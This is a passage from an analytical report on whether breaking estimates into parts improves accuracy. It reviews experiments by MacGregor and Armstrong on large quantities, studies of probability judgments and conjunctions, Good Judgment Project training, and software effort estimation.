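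| Problem | True answer | Direct | Decomposed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3* |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1* |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.54 million | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20* |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
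| Athletic shoes made per year (pairs) | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50* |
| Men's trousers made per year (pairs) | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| World wheat production (bushels) | 4.24 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6* |

Overall, the results fit the prediction. Decomposition helped with five of the six large quantities and hurt with three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong found the combined result significant for each set, but noted that their tests overstated the significance because the estimates weren't fully independent.

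The results for individual problems are less clear. Only three of the five gains on large quantities were significant on their own, and only one of the three losses on small quantities was. The coin is a clear exception to the rule, because decomposition significantly improved estimates of its circumference even though that number is neither large nor especially uncertain.

### Why it failed on some problems

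MacGregor and Armstrong also measured how widely people disagreed about the parts of six of these problems. For the coin, the presidents and the wheat, the parts were easier to estimate than the target. Decomposition improved the estimates for the coin and the wheat but made little difference for the presidents, whose number people could already guess to within about 20%. For *TV Guide*, bank failures and Argentine immigrants, the parts were no easier to estimate than the target, and decomposition made all three estimates worse.

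The rule "decompose if the parts are easier" works on five of these six problems, failing only on the presidents. The rule "decompose if the answer has seven or more digits" works on four, failing on the coin and *TV Guide*. A difference of one problem proves little, but these results give no reason to think the digit rule can replace checking the parts.

Decomposition failed worst on the question about Argentine immigrants. The calculation started from the population of the United States, which contributed little of the error because the median estimate of it was off by a factor of only about two. The other factors had to multiply to about 1 in 90,000 to bring roughly 250 million people down to 2,800. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 1 in 90,000 and 1 in 1,000, which would mean 250,000 immigrants a year. More than three-quarters of the decomposed estimates were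 too high, and a quarter were above 550,000. People who guessed a number in the thousands directly did far better.

The bank-failure problem also started from the national population, which MacGregor and Armstrong listed as a limitation of their experiment. Both breakdowns introduced a nine-digit number into a question whose answer had four digits, the opposite of what decomposition was supposed to do. The two large losses among the small quantities may therefore be evidence against those breakdowns, and a better choice of parts might have avoided the losses.

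MacGregor and Armstrong's quartiles show which way the estimates erred. The ranges below contain the middle half of them.

| Problem | True answer | Direct estimates | Decomposed estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.6 to 3.0 | 2.6 to 4.3 |
| Argentine immigrants | 2,800 | 2,000 to 20,000 | 4,000 to 550,000 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.54 million | 10,000 to 2.0 million | 2.5 to 5.8 million |
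| Athletic shoes (pairs) | 23.4 million | 1 to 100 million | 56 to 690 million |
| Men's trousers (pairs) | 124 million | 1 to 100 million | 117 million to 3.4 billion |
| Wheat (bushels) | 4.24 billion | 15 million to 30 billion | 4.5 to 35 billion |

Decomposition tended to raise people's answers. The upper quartile went up on nine of the ten problems and the lower quartile on eight. This helped greatly with the area of the United States and with car accidents, and it also helped with the coin, because direct estimates for all three were far too low. It made estimates of Argentine immigrants worse, because the direct estimates already tended to be too high. For shoes, more than three-quarters of the decomposed estimates were too high, so decomposition mostly replaced one large error with another.

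This suggests a different explanation for the extreme-and-uncertain rule. People underestimate very large totals, and these breakdowns pushed their answers up, so the two errors partly offset each other. Ten problems can't establish this, but it would explain the results on the coin and immigrant problems, one a success and the other a severe failure, without relying on the number of digits. If it is right, decomposition doesn't generally correct estimates of extreme numbers, and a breakdown that pushed answers down would make the underestimates worse.

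### The size of the gain

Dividing the error ratios instead of subtracting them reduces MacGregor and Armstrong's 20-fold improvement on large quantities to about fourfold. Their other main result from this experiment, a 458% increase in error on small quantities, shrinks even more.

The 458% figure is the midpoint of the differences for presidents and bank failures, where decomposition raised the error ratio by 10% and 87%. The typical loss of accuracy is therefore around 50%, and the tenfold loss for Argentine immigrants is an outlier. For someone who decomposes ordinary quantities, an occasional very large error is a greater concern than the typical loss.

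The measured gain also depends on the definition of "extreme." MacGregor and Armstrong first set the threshold at *more than* seven digits, partly because it divided the 1988 problems fairly evenly, but changed it to seven *or more* digits after the reanalysis. In the new experiment, this reclassified one problem from ordinary to extreme, the area of the United States, which showed a 20-fold gain. Under the original definition, the median gain on the five remaining extreme problems would have been only 1.7. Decomposition also usually helped on the dropout problem of 1975, whose answer of 2.69 million has seven digits too.

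They reported the change, and the direction of the results doesn't depend on it. But no problem in the new experiment had an answer between 4,004 and 3.54 million, so the experiment can't show where the benefit begins. The rule also depends on units because it counts digits, as MacGregor and Armstrong recognised. For example, the area of the United States is a seven-digit number in square miles and a ten-digit number in acres.

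The same difficulty affects very small numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to overestimate them, and a footnote gives the example of an American's chance of dying of botulism in the next year, which they put at 1 in 100 million. But in a country of 250 million people, that is equivalent to two or three deaths a year, so it's not obvious whether the quantity is extreme. They never tested a very small number. The smallest answer in their experiment was the circumference of the coin.

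### Whether confidence is a guide

MacGregor and Armstrong also looked for warning signs that an estimator could use without knowing the answer. For six of the problems, people rated their knowledge of the topic and their likely accuracy from 1 to 10 before answering. Afterwards they gave the probability that their answer was within 10% of the truth.

These three measures ranked the problems almost identically, with correlations above 0.99 across the six. A simple self-rating is therefore a quick way to find out which questions people consider hard, but it is much less useful for judging whether decomposition has worked. On the wheat problem, decomposition cut the error nearly sevenfold, yet people who decomposed put their chance of being within 10% at 19.9%, compared with 18.9% among those who estimated directly. On the immigrant problem, decomposition increased the error almost tenfold,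 but the average accuracy rating barely changed, from 2.38 to 2.32.

People who decomposed the problems rated their own knowledge lower on all six. MacGregor and Armstrong suggested that the extra work made the questions seem harder. In retrospect, they thought they should have asked how difficult each part was. Henrion and colleagues had asked this in a 1993 experiment, and their participants found the parts easier than the whole.

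People who decomposed were slightly better calibrated, but only because they were less confident. Across all ten problems, people who estimated directly expected 38.9% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 10.9% were. Those who decomposed expected 32.6% and achieved 9.0%. The gap between expectation and performance was therefore 23.6 percentage points with decomposition, compared with 28.0 without it. Decomposition could reduce an error from a factor of 90 to a factor of two, but it rarely produced an answer within 10% of the truth.

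MacGregor and Armstrong ended by proposing a procedure for deciding when to decompose an estimate. First, the analyst uses self-ratings to check that the target is uncertain. If it is, about 20 people estimate it in a pretest. The analyst considers decomposition only if the geometric mean of the top quarter of their answers has at least seven digits. The analyst then compares how widely people disagree about the target, the parts and the recombined answer, and keeps the direct estimate if people disagree least about it.

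That last step would have discarded their greatest success, the car-accident problem, where the decomposed estimates were more spread out than the direct ones but 50 times more accurate.

### The rule after 1994

In the 2001 review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor kept the central advice to use decomposition mainly for highly uncertain targets, such as those in the millions or more, and added quantities measured in an unfamiliar unit. This addition helps explain the area problem, since people with a fair idea of the country's width and height may have no feel for square miles.

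Green, Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Forecasting Principles*, report the review's overall result as a 42% reduction in error under high uncertainty, based on 15 tests in three studies. The 1975, 1988 and 1994 studies contain three, six and six extreme and uncertain problems, 15 in total, so this is probably a new summary of the same evidence. If the 42% refers to error ratios, it amounts to a 1.7-fold gain, which is far below twentyfold but close to the median gain in the original Wharton experiment.

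The rule was broadened even as the estimated benefit shrank. Armstrong (2001), in *Standards and Practices for Forecasting*, recommends decomposition for "extreme (very large or very small) numbers" and describes the evidence for decomposition as strong. Green and colleagues also include very small numbers. But Armstrong's two experiments, in 1975 and 1994, included no very small targets, and the one problem that required people to judge a tiny fraction produced a 47-fold error. The evidence for large totals is reasonably good, but the rule's extension to small probabilities began as a conjecture by analogy, and these experiments do not support it.

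There has also been little independent replication. MacGregor and Armstrong cited a 1993 experiment by Hora and colleagues, in which decomposition did better on three quantities of at least eight digits. But in a 2006 review of judgmental forecasting, Michael Lawrence and colleagues found little research from the previous 25 years on whether decomposition works, and few of the studies they found had compared it with holistic forecasts. In 2010, Green and colleagues still relied on MacGregor's 15 tests for evidence on judgmental decomposition.

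There is also limited evidence for the 2001 review's suggestion that people decompose a problem in several ways and reconcile the answers. MacGregor and Lichtenstein tried something similar in 1991, asking people to revise their answers in light of two estimates produced by different methods. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, people tended to average the two estimates.

Whether averaging the direct and decomposed estimates helps depends on which side of the truth each falls, as the 1994 quartiles illustrate. The typical answer here is the midpoint of each interquartile range on a logarithmic scale. For men's trousers, the direct estimate is 10 million pairs and the decomposed one is about 630 million. Their geometric mean is 79 million, much closer to the true 124 million than either estimate. For the area of the United States, the direct estimate is about 140,000 square miles and the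 decomposed one is about 3.8 million, which is nearly right. Their geometric mean is 730,000, too low by a factor of almost five.

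## Experiments on probabilities and probability distributions

A single best guess at a quantity doesn't show how sure the estimator is, so some researchers have asked people for a *subjective probability distribution*, which gives how likely they think various values are. Others have asked for the probability of an event. Decomposition has a more mixed record on both tasks than on estimates of large totals.

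### Distributions for unknown quantities

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked one group to estimate a set of almanac quantities by giving five fractiles for each. A fractile is a value that the truth has a stated chance of falling below, so someone's 0.25 fractile for the number of American dentists is a figure they think has a one-in-four chance of being too high. In two other conditions, people gave fractiles for the components of each quantity instead, and in one of these the researchers had chosen the components.

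Decomposition did not significantly improve accuracy or calibration. Direct estimates tended to be too low and decomposed ones too high. Participants found the components easier to judge than the whole, so how easy a judgment felt was a poor guide to whether decomposition would help.

Hora, Dodd and Hora, also in 1993, found much better calibration with decomposition. But they tested only three quantities, and calibration figures from so few questions can mislead. If 100 people each judge three quantities, they produce 300 distributions but there are only three true values to compare them with, and people who answer the same question tend to err in the same direction. A decomposition that happens to move most answers to the true value for one quantity can therefore change the result for up to a third of the distributions.

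The size of the quantities may also matter. All three of Hora and colleagues' quantities had at least eight digits, and direct estimates tend to be least accurate for quantities that large. Suppose people's direct estimates of a large total have an error spread of 1.0 in base-10 logs, so they are typically wrong by a factor of ten, but the distributions they state have a spread of only 0.3. If the errors are normally distributed, the middle half of each stated distribution will contain the truth 16% of the time. Suppose people instead estimate four factors that multiply to the total, with an error spread of 0.3 and a stated spread of 0.15 for each. If the errors are independent, the product has an error spread of 0.6 and a stated spread of 0.3, and the middle half contains the truth 26% of the time.

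Calibration improves even though people are overconfident about every factor. For a more ordinary quantity, where direct estimates already have an error of 0.6 and a stated spread of 0.3, the same breakdown changes nothing. It can also do harm, since the hit rate falls to 17% if the factors' errors have a correlation of 0.5 but the analyst combines the distributions as if they were independent.

The reversal that Henrion and colleagues found suggests another explanation. In MacGregor and Armstrong's 1994 experiment, decomposition slightly improved calibration by making people less confident, and it also tended to raise their answers. Raising an estimate helps when it is far too low but overshoots when it is only a little too low. Direct estimates of three very large quantities could easily all be far too low, while a broader set would include some that are only a little too low. This would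 reconcile the two 1993 results, but neither experiment was designed to test it.

### Averaging over conditions

*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports the clearest success for decomposed probabilities, in two experiments with 32 general-knowledge questions. Graduate business students answered some questions directly and others by conditioned assessment, then repeated the questionnaire, which showed how much their answers varied. The averaged probabilities from conditioned assessment varied less than the direct ones and had better quadratic scores.

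Kleinmuntz and his co-authors gave two reasons for the improvement. One is that averaging cancels some of the random error, as the 1988 model by Ravinder and colleagues predicts. The other is that it makes people's answers less extreme. Suppose a student is 95% sure that a certain film won the Oscar for best picture, but that only 75% of the statements she feels this sure about are true. Asked to consider whether its director also won, she gives the film a 0.95 chance if so and 0.55 if not, and puts the chance that the director won at 0.6. The average is 0.79. Her expected penalty for being wrong about the probability falls from 0.04 to 0.0016. (The numbers are invented.)

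An earlier experiment on similar calculations found no such gain. Burns and Pearl (1980), in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, first collected a set of known facts by giving 107 engineering undergraduates at UCLA a questionnaire of 24 yes/no questions. The questions formed 12 pairs, and in each pair one fact was a plausible cause of the other. One pair was about whether the student's mother had blue eyes and whether the student did. Another was about typing lessons at school and current typing speed.

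Burns and Pearl then paid 58 graduate students, according to their accuracy, to estimate the proportions of undergraduates who had given various answers. For each pair, a graduate student made three estimates. Some reasoned from cause to effect and others from effect to cause. Either set of three determines all the proportions in the other set:

```
X = mother has blue eyes, Y = student has blue eyes

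Judged:    P(X) = 0.30    P(Y | X) = 0.60    P(Y | not X) = 0.20
Computed:  P(Y)     = 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.32
           P(X | Y) = 0.60 × 0.30 / 0.32         = 0.56
```

The judged figures are invented. The first computed line averages over conditions, and the second applies Bayes' theorem, which reverses the direction of a conditional probability. Another group had judged both quantities directly, so Burns and Pearl could score the two methods against the same true proportion.

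Burns and Pearl made 48 comparisons, four conditional probabilities for each of the 12 pairs. Nine showed a significant difference, with the computed estimate more accurate in five and the direct estimate in four. They had expected reasoning from cause to effect to work better, because they believed it came more naturally to people, but it was better in only six of the nine. They warned that forcing people to make less natural judgments could produce worse answers than asking the question directly.

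The two experiments' results may differ because the business students' direct answers were too extreme, so an average that pulled them toward the middle improved them, whereas the UCLA estimates were, if anything, already too close to the middle. Another possible reason is that Bayes' theorem involves dividing one judgment by another, which doesn't cancel errors as reliably as averaging does.

Burns and Pearl also described an earlier study by Charles Gettys and colleagues, *Multiple-stage probabilistic information processing* (1973), in which people judged the odds on a hypothesis after several stages of evidence. In an experiment on students' heights, test scores, sex and majors, direct judgments were almost as accurate as answers computed by Bayes' theorem. In a second experiment, which involved drawing from urns, the computed answers were clearly better. But Gettys and colleagues computed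 these answers from the data they had shown people, whereas a decomposed estimate has to use people's judgments of the parts. Their study therefore measured how well people combine evidence, without the errors that judged inputs would add.

In 1988 Wright, Saunders and Ayton compared the consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic and recomposed forecasts. A forecaster is consistent if she gives the same answer when asked again, and coherent if her answers obey the laws of probability. Computing a forecast from its parts makes it coherent with those parts, but it does not make the forecast calibrated, because a person's beliefs about an election can be coherent and still all be wrong.

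### The pull toward 0.5

In 65% of Burns and Pearl's cases, the true proportion was closer to 0 or 1 than the average estimate was. They called this a slight trend, since chance alone would give about 50%.

A later experiment at the University of Basel found a larger effect. In *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) showed 29 undergraduates marbles drawn from five boxes, which held solid and striped marbles in various proportions. The students saw 40 marbles from every box in each of two rounds, and the researchers made the samples match the true proportions exactly to rule out sampling error. The students then estimated the probability of drawing a solid or a striped marble from each box.

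| True probability | Average estimates |
|---|---|
| 0.95 (two boxes) | 0.83, 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.71, 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.53, 0.49 |
| 0.20 | 0.32, 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 0.24, 0.27 |

The average estimate for an event with a probability of 0.05 was about five times too high. Some students answered almost at random, which probably explains part of the error. The average error over all the estimates was only 0.03 to 0.04, but this doesn't show that people judged single events well, because overestimates of the unlikely events largely cancelled underestimates of the likely ones.

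In a second experiment, a new group of students saw 100 marbles from each box in every round and gave their estimates immediately after seeing the draws. The pull toward the middle was weaker. Students who later had their estimates displayed on the screen estimated a true 0.85 as 0.83 and a true 0.25 as 0.28. The other students, who did the same sampling, gave 0.78 and 0.34. Better evidence and less reliance on memory seem to reduce the pull, though the difference between the two groups suggests that its strength also varies a good deal between groups of people.

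Random error can make people's probabilities too extreme on general-knowledge questions and too moderate in these experiments. When someone gives a probability of 0.95 to a set of events, some get that figure only because the person happened to overrate them, so fewer than 95% will occur. But people can underrate an event whose true probability is 0.95 by much more than they can overrate it, so their average estimate for such events will be below 0.95.

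In the Basel table, people tend to say 0.83 when the true probability is 0.95, but an analyst who sees 0.83 in a probability chain can't simply replace it with 0.95. The likely true probability behind a judgment of 0.83 also depends on how common events of each probability are.

### Direct judgments of conjunctions

A *conjunction* is an event that requires several others to occur, such as winning three bets in a row. Since the late 1960s, experimenters have found that people who judge the probability of a conjunction directly overestimate it. This is the main experimental argument for multiplying the probabilities of the parts instead.

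Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a compound of several. Their choices implied that they judged the probability of a compound as too close to the probability of its components, so they overestimated the chance that all of several events would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. Paul Slovic found in 1969 that people much preferred a gamble that required four fairly likely events to a gamble on one event with the same chance of winning. For example, if that chance were 0.2, each of the four events would have a probability of about 0.67. Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1971), in *Evaluation of Compound Probabilities in Sequential Choice*, also found substantial overestimation.

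Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, tested whether the type of event affected people's estimates of conjunctions. The events varied in whether they were repetitive or unique and whether they were causally linked. People seemed to use different strategies for different kinds of event, but every strategy led to overestimates.

*Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* (Fischhoff, 1985) reports the experiment most relevant to small probabilities. Fischhoff showed people three spinners, each with a black sector, and asked how likely all three arrows were to land in the black. The true probability was 0.125, 0.016 or 0.002, depending on the problem. In the simplest version of the 0.002 problem, each sector covered an eighth of its circle.

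Fischhoff tried several ways of making the question more natural. Some people imagined winning $100 if all three arrows landed in the black. For others, the spinners stood for a leak from a hazardous-waste landfill, exposure to the leaked chemicals, and illness from the exposure. Others made up their own events. However he asked the question, many people misunderstood how conjunctions work. Fewer than half consistently gave the conjunction a probability no higher than that of its least likely event. Even those who followed this rule tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

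He saw a dilemma in this for anyone trying to explain a rare risk. People have little feel for a probability of 0.002, which is a reason to break it into larger ones. But when they see several moderate probabilities, they tend to overestimate the chance that all the events will occur. A decomposed estimate avoids this overestimate only if someone multiplies the probabilities instead of judging the combined chance by intuition.

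Nilsson and colleagues tested one explanation for the exaggeration. They proposed that people average the two probabilities, giving more weight to the smaller one:

```
averaging rule:  0.8 × lower probability + 0.2 × higher probability

For events with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8:
averaging    0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56
multiplying  0.5 × 0.8             = 0.40
```

Anyone who follows the averaging rule will overestimate the conjunction of two independent, uncertain events, because an average can't be lower than the smaller of the two probabilities, and the true probability of the conjunction always is. In the first Basel experiment, students overestimated conjunctions by 0.17 to 0.18 on average. Seeing more marbles improved their estimates of single events and their ranking of the conjunctions, but did not reduce the overestimation. Among the students who answered consistently, averaging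 predicted answers better than multiplication for 14 out of 19 in the first round and 13 out of 21 in the second.

The second experiment measured how much memory mattered. Students who had to remember their estimates of the single events overestimated conjunctions by 0.20, compared with 0.08 for those who could see their estimates on the screen. The averaging rule still described half of the students in the latter group better. Most participants were psychology students who had taken at least one statistics course.

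Experienced bettors make this error too. Juslin (2015), in *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference*, describes studies of people who had bet on football at least a couple of times a month for ten years or more. They converted bookmakers' odds into probabilities extremely accurately and allowed for the bookmakers' profit margin. But when the researchers added a likely result to a bet on an unlikely one, the bettors thought the combined bet was more probable than the unlikely result alone and would pay more for it.

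These findings show that multiplication is better than intuition at *combining* probabilities, but whether the product is more accurate also depends on the probabilities being multiplied. The next table combines the average estimates for single boxes from the first Basel experiment in two ways. The averaging rule stands in for a typical direct judgment.

| True probabilities of the two events | True conjunction | Estimates multiplied | Estimates averaged by the 80/20 rule |
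|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 and 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 0.20 and 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.065 | 0.25 |

Multiplying is much more accurate than averaging for unlikely events, though its answer for the last pair is still 26 times too high. It is less accurate for two very likely events. The students underestimated both probabilities, and multiplying compounds the error, while the averaging rule's upward bias partly offsets it. If six independent events each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all six happen is 0.74. Six estimates of 0.825 multiply to 0.32, while their average is 0.825.

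This calculation uses group averages, and no participant in Basel judged a conjunction of six events. But it suggests that overestimation of conjunctions is a weaker argument for multiplying than it first appears. The argument is good when the steps are unlikely or people can judge them accurately. When every step is very likely and people's estimates of each one are too close to the middle of the scale, an intuitive estimate of the whole conjunction may be more accurate than the product.

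### Noisy inputs and additive rules

Juslin, Nilsson and Winman made a more general case for intuition in *Probability theory, not the very guide of life* (2009). They argued that people rarely know the probabilities of single events exactly. When the inputs are noisy, an additive rule such as the weighted average can be as accurate as multiplication.

They tested this with a computer simulation that estimated the probabilities of single events from noisy samples, combined the estimates by each rule, and compared the results with the true probabilities of the conjunctions. According to Nilsson and colleagues, the weighted average correlated with the true values as strongly as the product did. Its correlation was highest when the lower probability had a weight of 0.8, regardless of how noisy the inputs were.

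A simpler calculation reproduces the effect. Two independent events each have a true probability that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. An estimator watches a few trials of each event and uses the observed frequencies as her estimates, then either multiplies them or applies the 80/20 rule. The typical error below is the square root of the average squared error.

| Trials of each event | Correlation with truth, multiplying | Correlation with truth, averaging | Typical error, multiplying | Typical error, averaging |
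|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

With one or two trials, the averaging rule does about as well as multiplication on both correlation and typical error. With five trials, the correlations are still equal, but the averaging rule's typical error is about a third larger because its answers are 0.13 too high on average. Correlation doesn't reflect this bias because it measures whether the estimator gets the order and spacing of the conjunctions roughly right, and adding 0.13 to every answer changes neither.

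The case for the additive rule is strongest when someone has very little information about each event or only needs to know which of several conjunctions is likelier, as a bettor choosing between two doubles might. But someone can't use it to judge whether a disaster that requires a long series of unlikely steps has a probability of 1 in 10 or 1 in 1,000. If six steps each have a probability of 0.1, the true probability of all six is one in a million, but any weighted average of the six is 0.1.

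The noise argument is right that multiplication can produce a result no better than its inputs, but it doesn't follow that people should combine the inputs intuitively. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) later looked for ways to present probabilities so that people could combine them by adding. In one experiment, described in Juslin's 2015 article, participants worked through 30 medical-diagnosis problems that required Bayes' theorem. They did poorly with ordinary probabilities, even after the researchers had explained the calculation with numerical examples. When the problems instead used the logarithms of odds, which only had to be added, participants who received the explanation matched Bayes' theorem perfectly.

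Their difficulty was therefore with multiplying in their heads, which a spreadsheet can do for them. As Juslin acknowledged, the experiment does not show whether people can work out for themselves *what* to calculate, which someone building a probability chain also has to do.

### Whether anyone has tested a chain

None of the experiments in this table properly tested a probability chain. In a proper test, researchers would ask some people to judge the probability of each step given the earlier ones and multiply the answers. They would ask others to judge the final event directly, then score both groups against what happened.

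| Study | Operation | Difference from a test of a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Henrion and colleagues; Hora and colleagues | Distributions for quantities, computed from components | The targets were quantities, not events |
| *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* | Averaging over conditions | Nobody multiplied successive steps |
| Burns and Pearl | Averaging over conditions; Bayes' theorem | The calculations reversed or averaged conditional probabilities |
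| Gettys and colleagues | Bayes' theorem over several stages | The computed answers used actual data, not judged parts |
| Bar-Hillel; Fischhoff | Direct judgment of conjunctions | The experimenters fixed the probabilities of the parts |
| Nilsson and colleagues | Direct judgment of two-event conjunctions | The events were independent, and the researchers used multiplication to predict answers, not to replace them |
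| Juslin, Nilsson and Winman | Multiplying compared with averaging | A computer supplied the estimates |

We can learn little about chains from the successes with averaging, because averaging tends to cancel errors that multiplication compounds. The Basel experiments are the closest test of chains, since people judged both the parts and the whole and the researchers knew the correct answers. But the marbles came from separate boxes, so the draws were independent. The students never had to consider how the first draw should change their estimate for the second, which is the hardest part of judging a chain.

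*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, looked for evidence on chains in particular. It noted that several forecasters multiply the probabilities of successive conditions, and that critics say this reliably produces probabilities that are too low. The available research seemed too different from this practice to settle the matter. The post quoted the 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which cites a warning from Paul Goodwin and George Wright that decomposition can reduce accuracy. This can happen when the parts are less familiar or psychologically more complex than the whole, or when making so many judgments tires people. In a chain, estimating the probability of the sixth step given the first five could easily be harder than estimating the probability of the final event directly.

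The post proposes an experiment in which about four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question and decide at random whether to decompose it. Working in parallel, they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, but that would probably be too few. If individual quadratic scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two groups of 35 forecasts has a standard error of 0.06, so only a gap of about 0.12 could be distinguished from chance. That is nearly half the difference between a perfect score of 0 and the 0.25 earned by answering 0.5 to every question. The test would be more sensitive if different forecasters answered the same questions by each method, because the difficulty of the questions would no longer add to the noise.

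## Evidence from forecasting and project estimation

Most people in the experiments described so far had a few minutes to answer questions from memory. Forecasters and project managers usually have more time, can look things up, and often know the subject well. Researchers can still score their estimates by later checking whether the event happened or how many hours the project took.

### Geopolitical forecasting

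IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored four forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Tetlock and Dan Gardner turned its lessons into ten "commandments" in their 2015 book *Superforecasting*. The second is to break problems that look intractable into smaller ones that forecasters can work on. According to Farnam Street, a blog that summarises the book, this is meant to separate what forecasters can know from what they can't, and so expose hidden assumptions.

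Gardner (2016), in *Superforecasting*, the slides for a talk, gave an example from the tournaments. The question was whether French or Swiss investigators would find elevated levels of polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. One thing had to be true for the answer to be yes: scientists had to be able to detect polonium eight years after his death. There were then three ways it could have got there. Israel might have poisoned him, a Palestinian rival might have done so, or someone might have planted it. With invented probabilities, the calculation is:

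```
P(yes) = P(detectable) × [P(Israel) + P(rival) + P(planted)]
       = 0.8 × (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10)
       = 0.28
```

Someone who considers only whether Israel poisoned Arafat gets a probability of 0.12. The breakdown corrects this by adding other routes to the same outcome, so it is mostly segmentation, with one multiplication. The Arafat example is therefore a poor model for a probability chain, which includes only events that must all happen.

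*Philip Tetlock's 10 Commandments of Superforecasting*, a page from Good Judgment, the forecasting company Tetlock co-founded, describes the commandments as "experimentally demonstrated" to improve accuracy. The Good Judgment Project ran a large randomised experiment on training, and *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for all four years. Volunteers received either a training module of less than an hour or no training. They forecast questions that intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date.

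The table gives average Brier scores, a form of quadratic score. Chang and colleagues added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so their scores are twice as large as the quadratic scores used earlier in this report would be for the same forecasts. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every yes/no question scores 0.5.

| Year and training | Untrained | Trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probabilistic reasoning | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
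| 1, scenarios | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, both combined | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3, with political principles added | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4, nearly the same as year 3 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

This is good evidence that short training improves real forecasts, but the training covered many techniques. The first probabilistic-reasoning module taught people to look at how often similar events had happened, use historical trends and mathematical models, average several estimates, and watch for common biases. By the third year the researchers were teaching ten principles, including updating forecasts and learning from mistakes, but none of the ten was to break a question into parts.

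The scenario module came closest to teaching decomposition. It taught people to make their probabilities add up correctly, identify the main causes at work, challenge their assumptions, and consider the best and worst cases. Its trainees did no better than those who learned probabilistic reasoning, and the researchers merged the two modules the next year. Chang and colleagues wrote that they had designed the training to win the tournament, not to measure what each principle contributed, so the results can't be credited to decomposition, even in part.

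Ríos Insua, Banks and colleagues nevertheless treat the case as settled. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis as a Decomposition Method for Structured Expert Judgement Modelling*, they call decomposition a key strategy behind the superforecasters' success, citing Tetlock and Gardner's book. Researchers selected the superforecasters for their accuracy, taking the top 2% of forecasters from each group. Many superforecasters broke questions into parts, but that alone doesn't show that doing so made them more accurate.

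### Software projects

Studies of software estimation test decomposition more directly. A manager can estimate the hours for a whole project (top-down estimation) or estimate the hours for each activity and add them up (bottom-up estimation). Bottom-up estimation is what this report calls segmentation.

Connolly and Dean's *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* (1997) describes two experiments in which advanced programming students estimated how long they would take to complete a project and each of its subtasks. According to a later summary by the software researcher Magne Jørgensen, decomposition improved accuracy in one experiment but not in the other.

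The students also gave probability distributions for their times, and these were far too narrow. Almost half of the actual times fell in the 1% tails, where only one or two in a hundred should have fallen. Estimating the subtasks did not reduce this error.

In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen had seven teams at the Norwegian branch of a large IT consultancy estimate two of the company's own projects from the written specifications. Each team had an experienced project manager and one or two developers. Project A had taken 1,340 hours and project B took 766. Four teams estimated A by adding up estimates for activities such as design, programming, testing, documentation and meetings, and estimated B as a whole. The other three did the reverse.

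Adding up activities gave an average error of 23% on project A, compared with 45% for whole-project estimates. On project B the errors were 31% and 55%, respectively. The table rearranges Jørgensen's results by team to show where the difference came from. The two errors in each row are for different projects.

| Team | Recalled a similar project and its hours | Error, whole project | Error, sum of activities |
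|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 75% | 43% |
| 2 | no | 25% | 21% |
| 3 | yes | 12% | 14% |
| 4 | no | 109% | 12% |
| 5 | no | 64% | 52% |
| 6 | no | 60% | 1% |
| 7 | yes | 12% | 40% |

Five of the seven teams were more accurate when they added up activities. The other two were the only teams that could remember a similar project and how long it had taken, and their direct estimates were off by just 12%. Jørgensen concluded that companies should estimate bottom-up unless they have experience of very similar projects. This fits MacGregor and Armstrong's first condition, that the target should be hard to estimate directly, and gives a practical way to test whether that condition holds.

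The gain was modest compared with those in laboratory studies. Across all 14 estimates, the geometric mean of the error ratios was 1.57 for whole-project estimates and 1.26 for sums of the parts, a 1.25-fold improvement. The whole-project estimates were never wrong by more than a factor of 2.5, so there was much less error to remove than in the question about car accidents.

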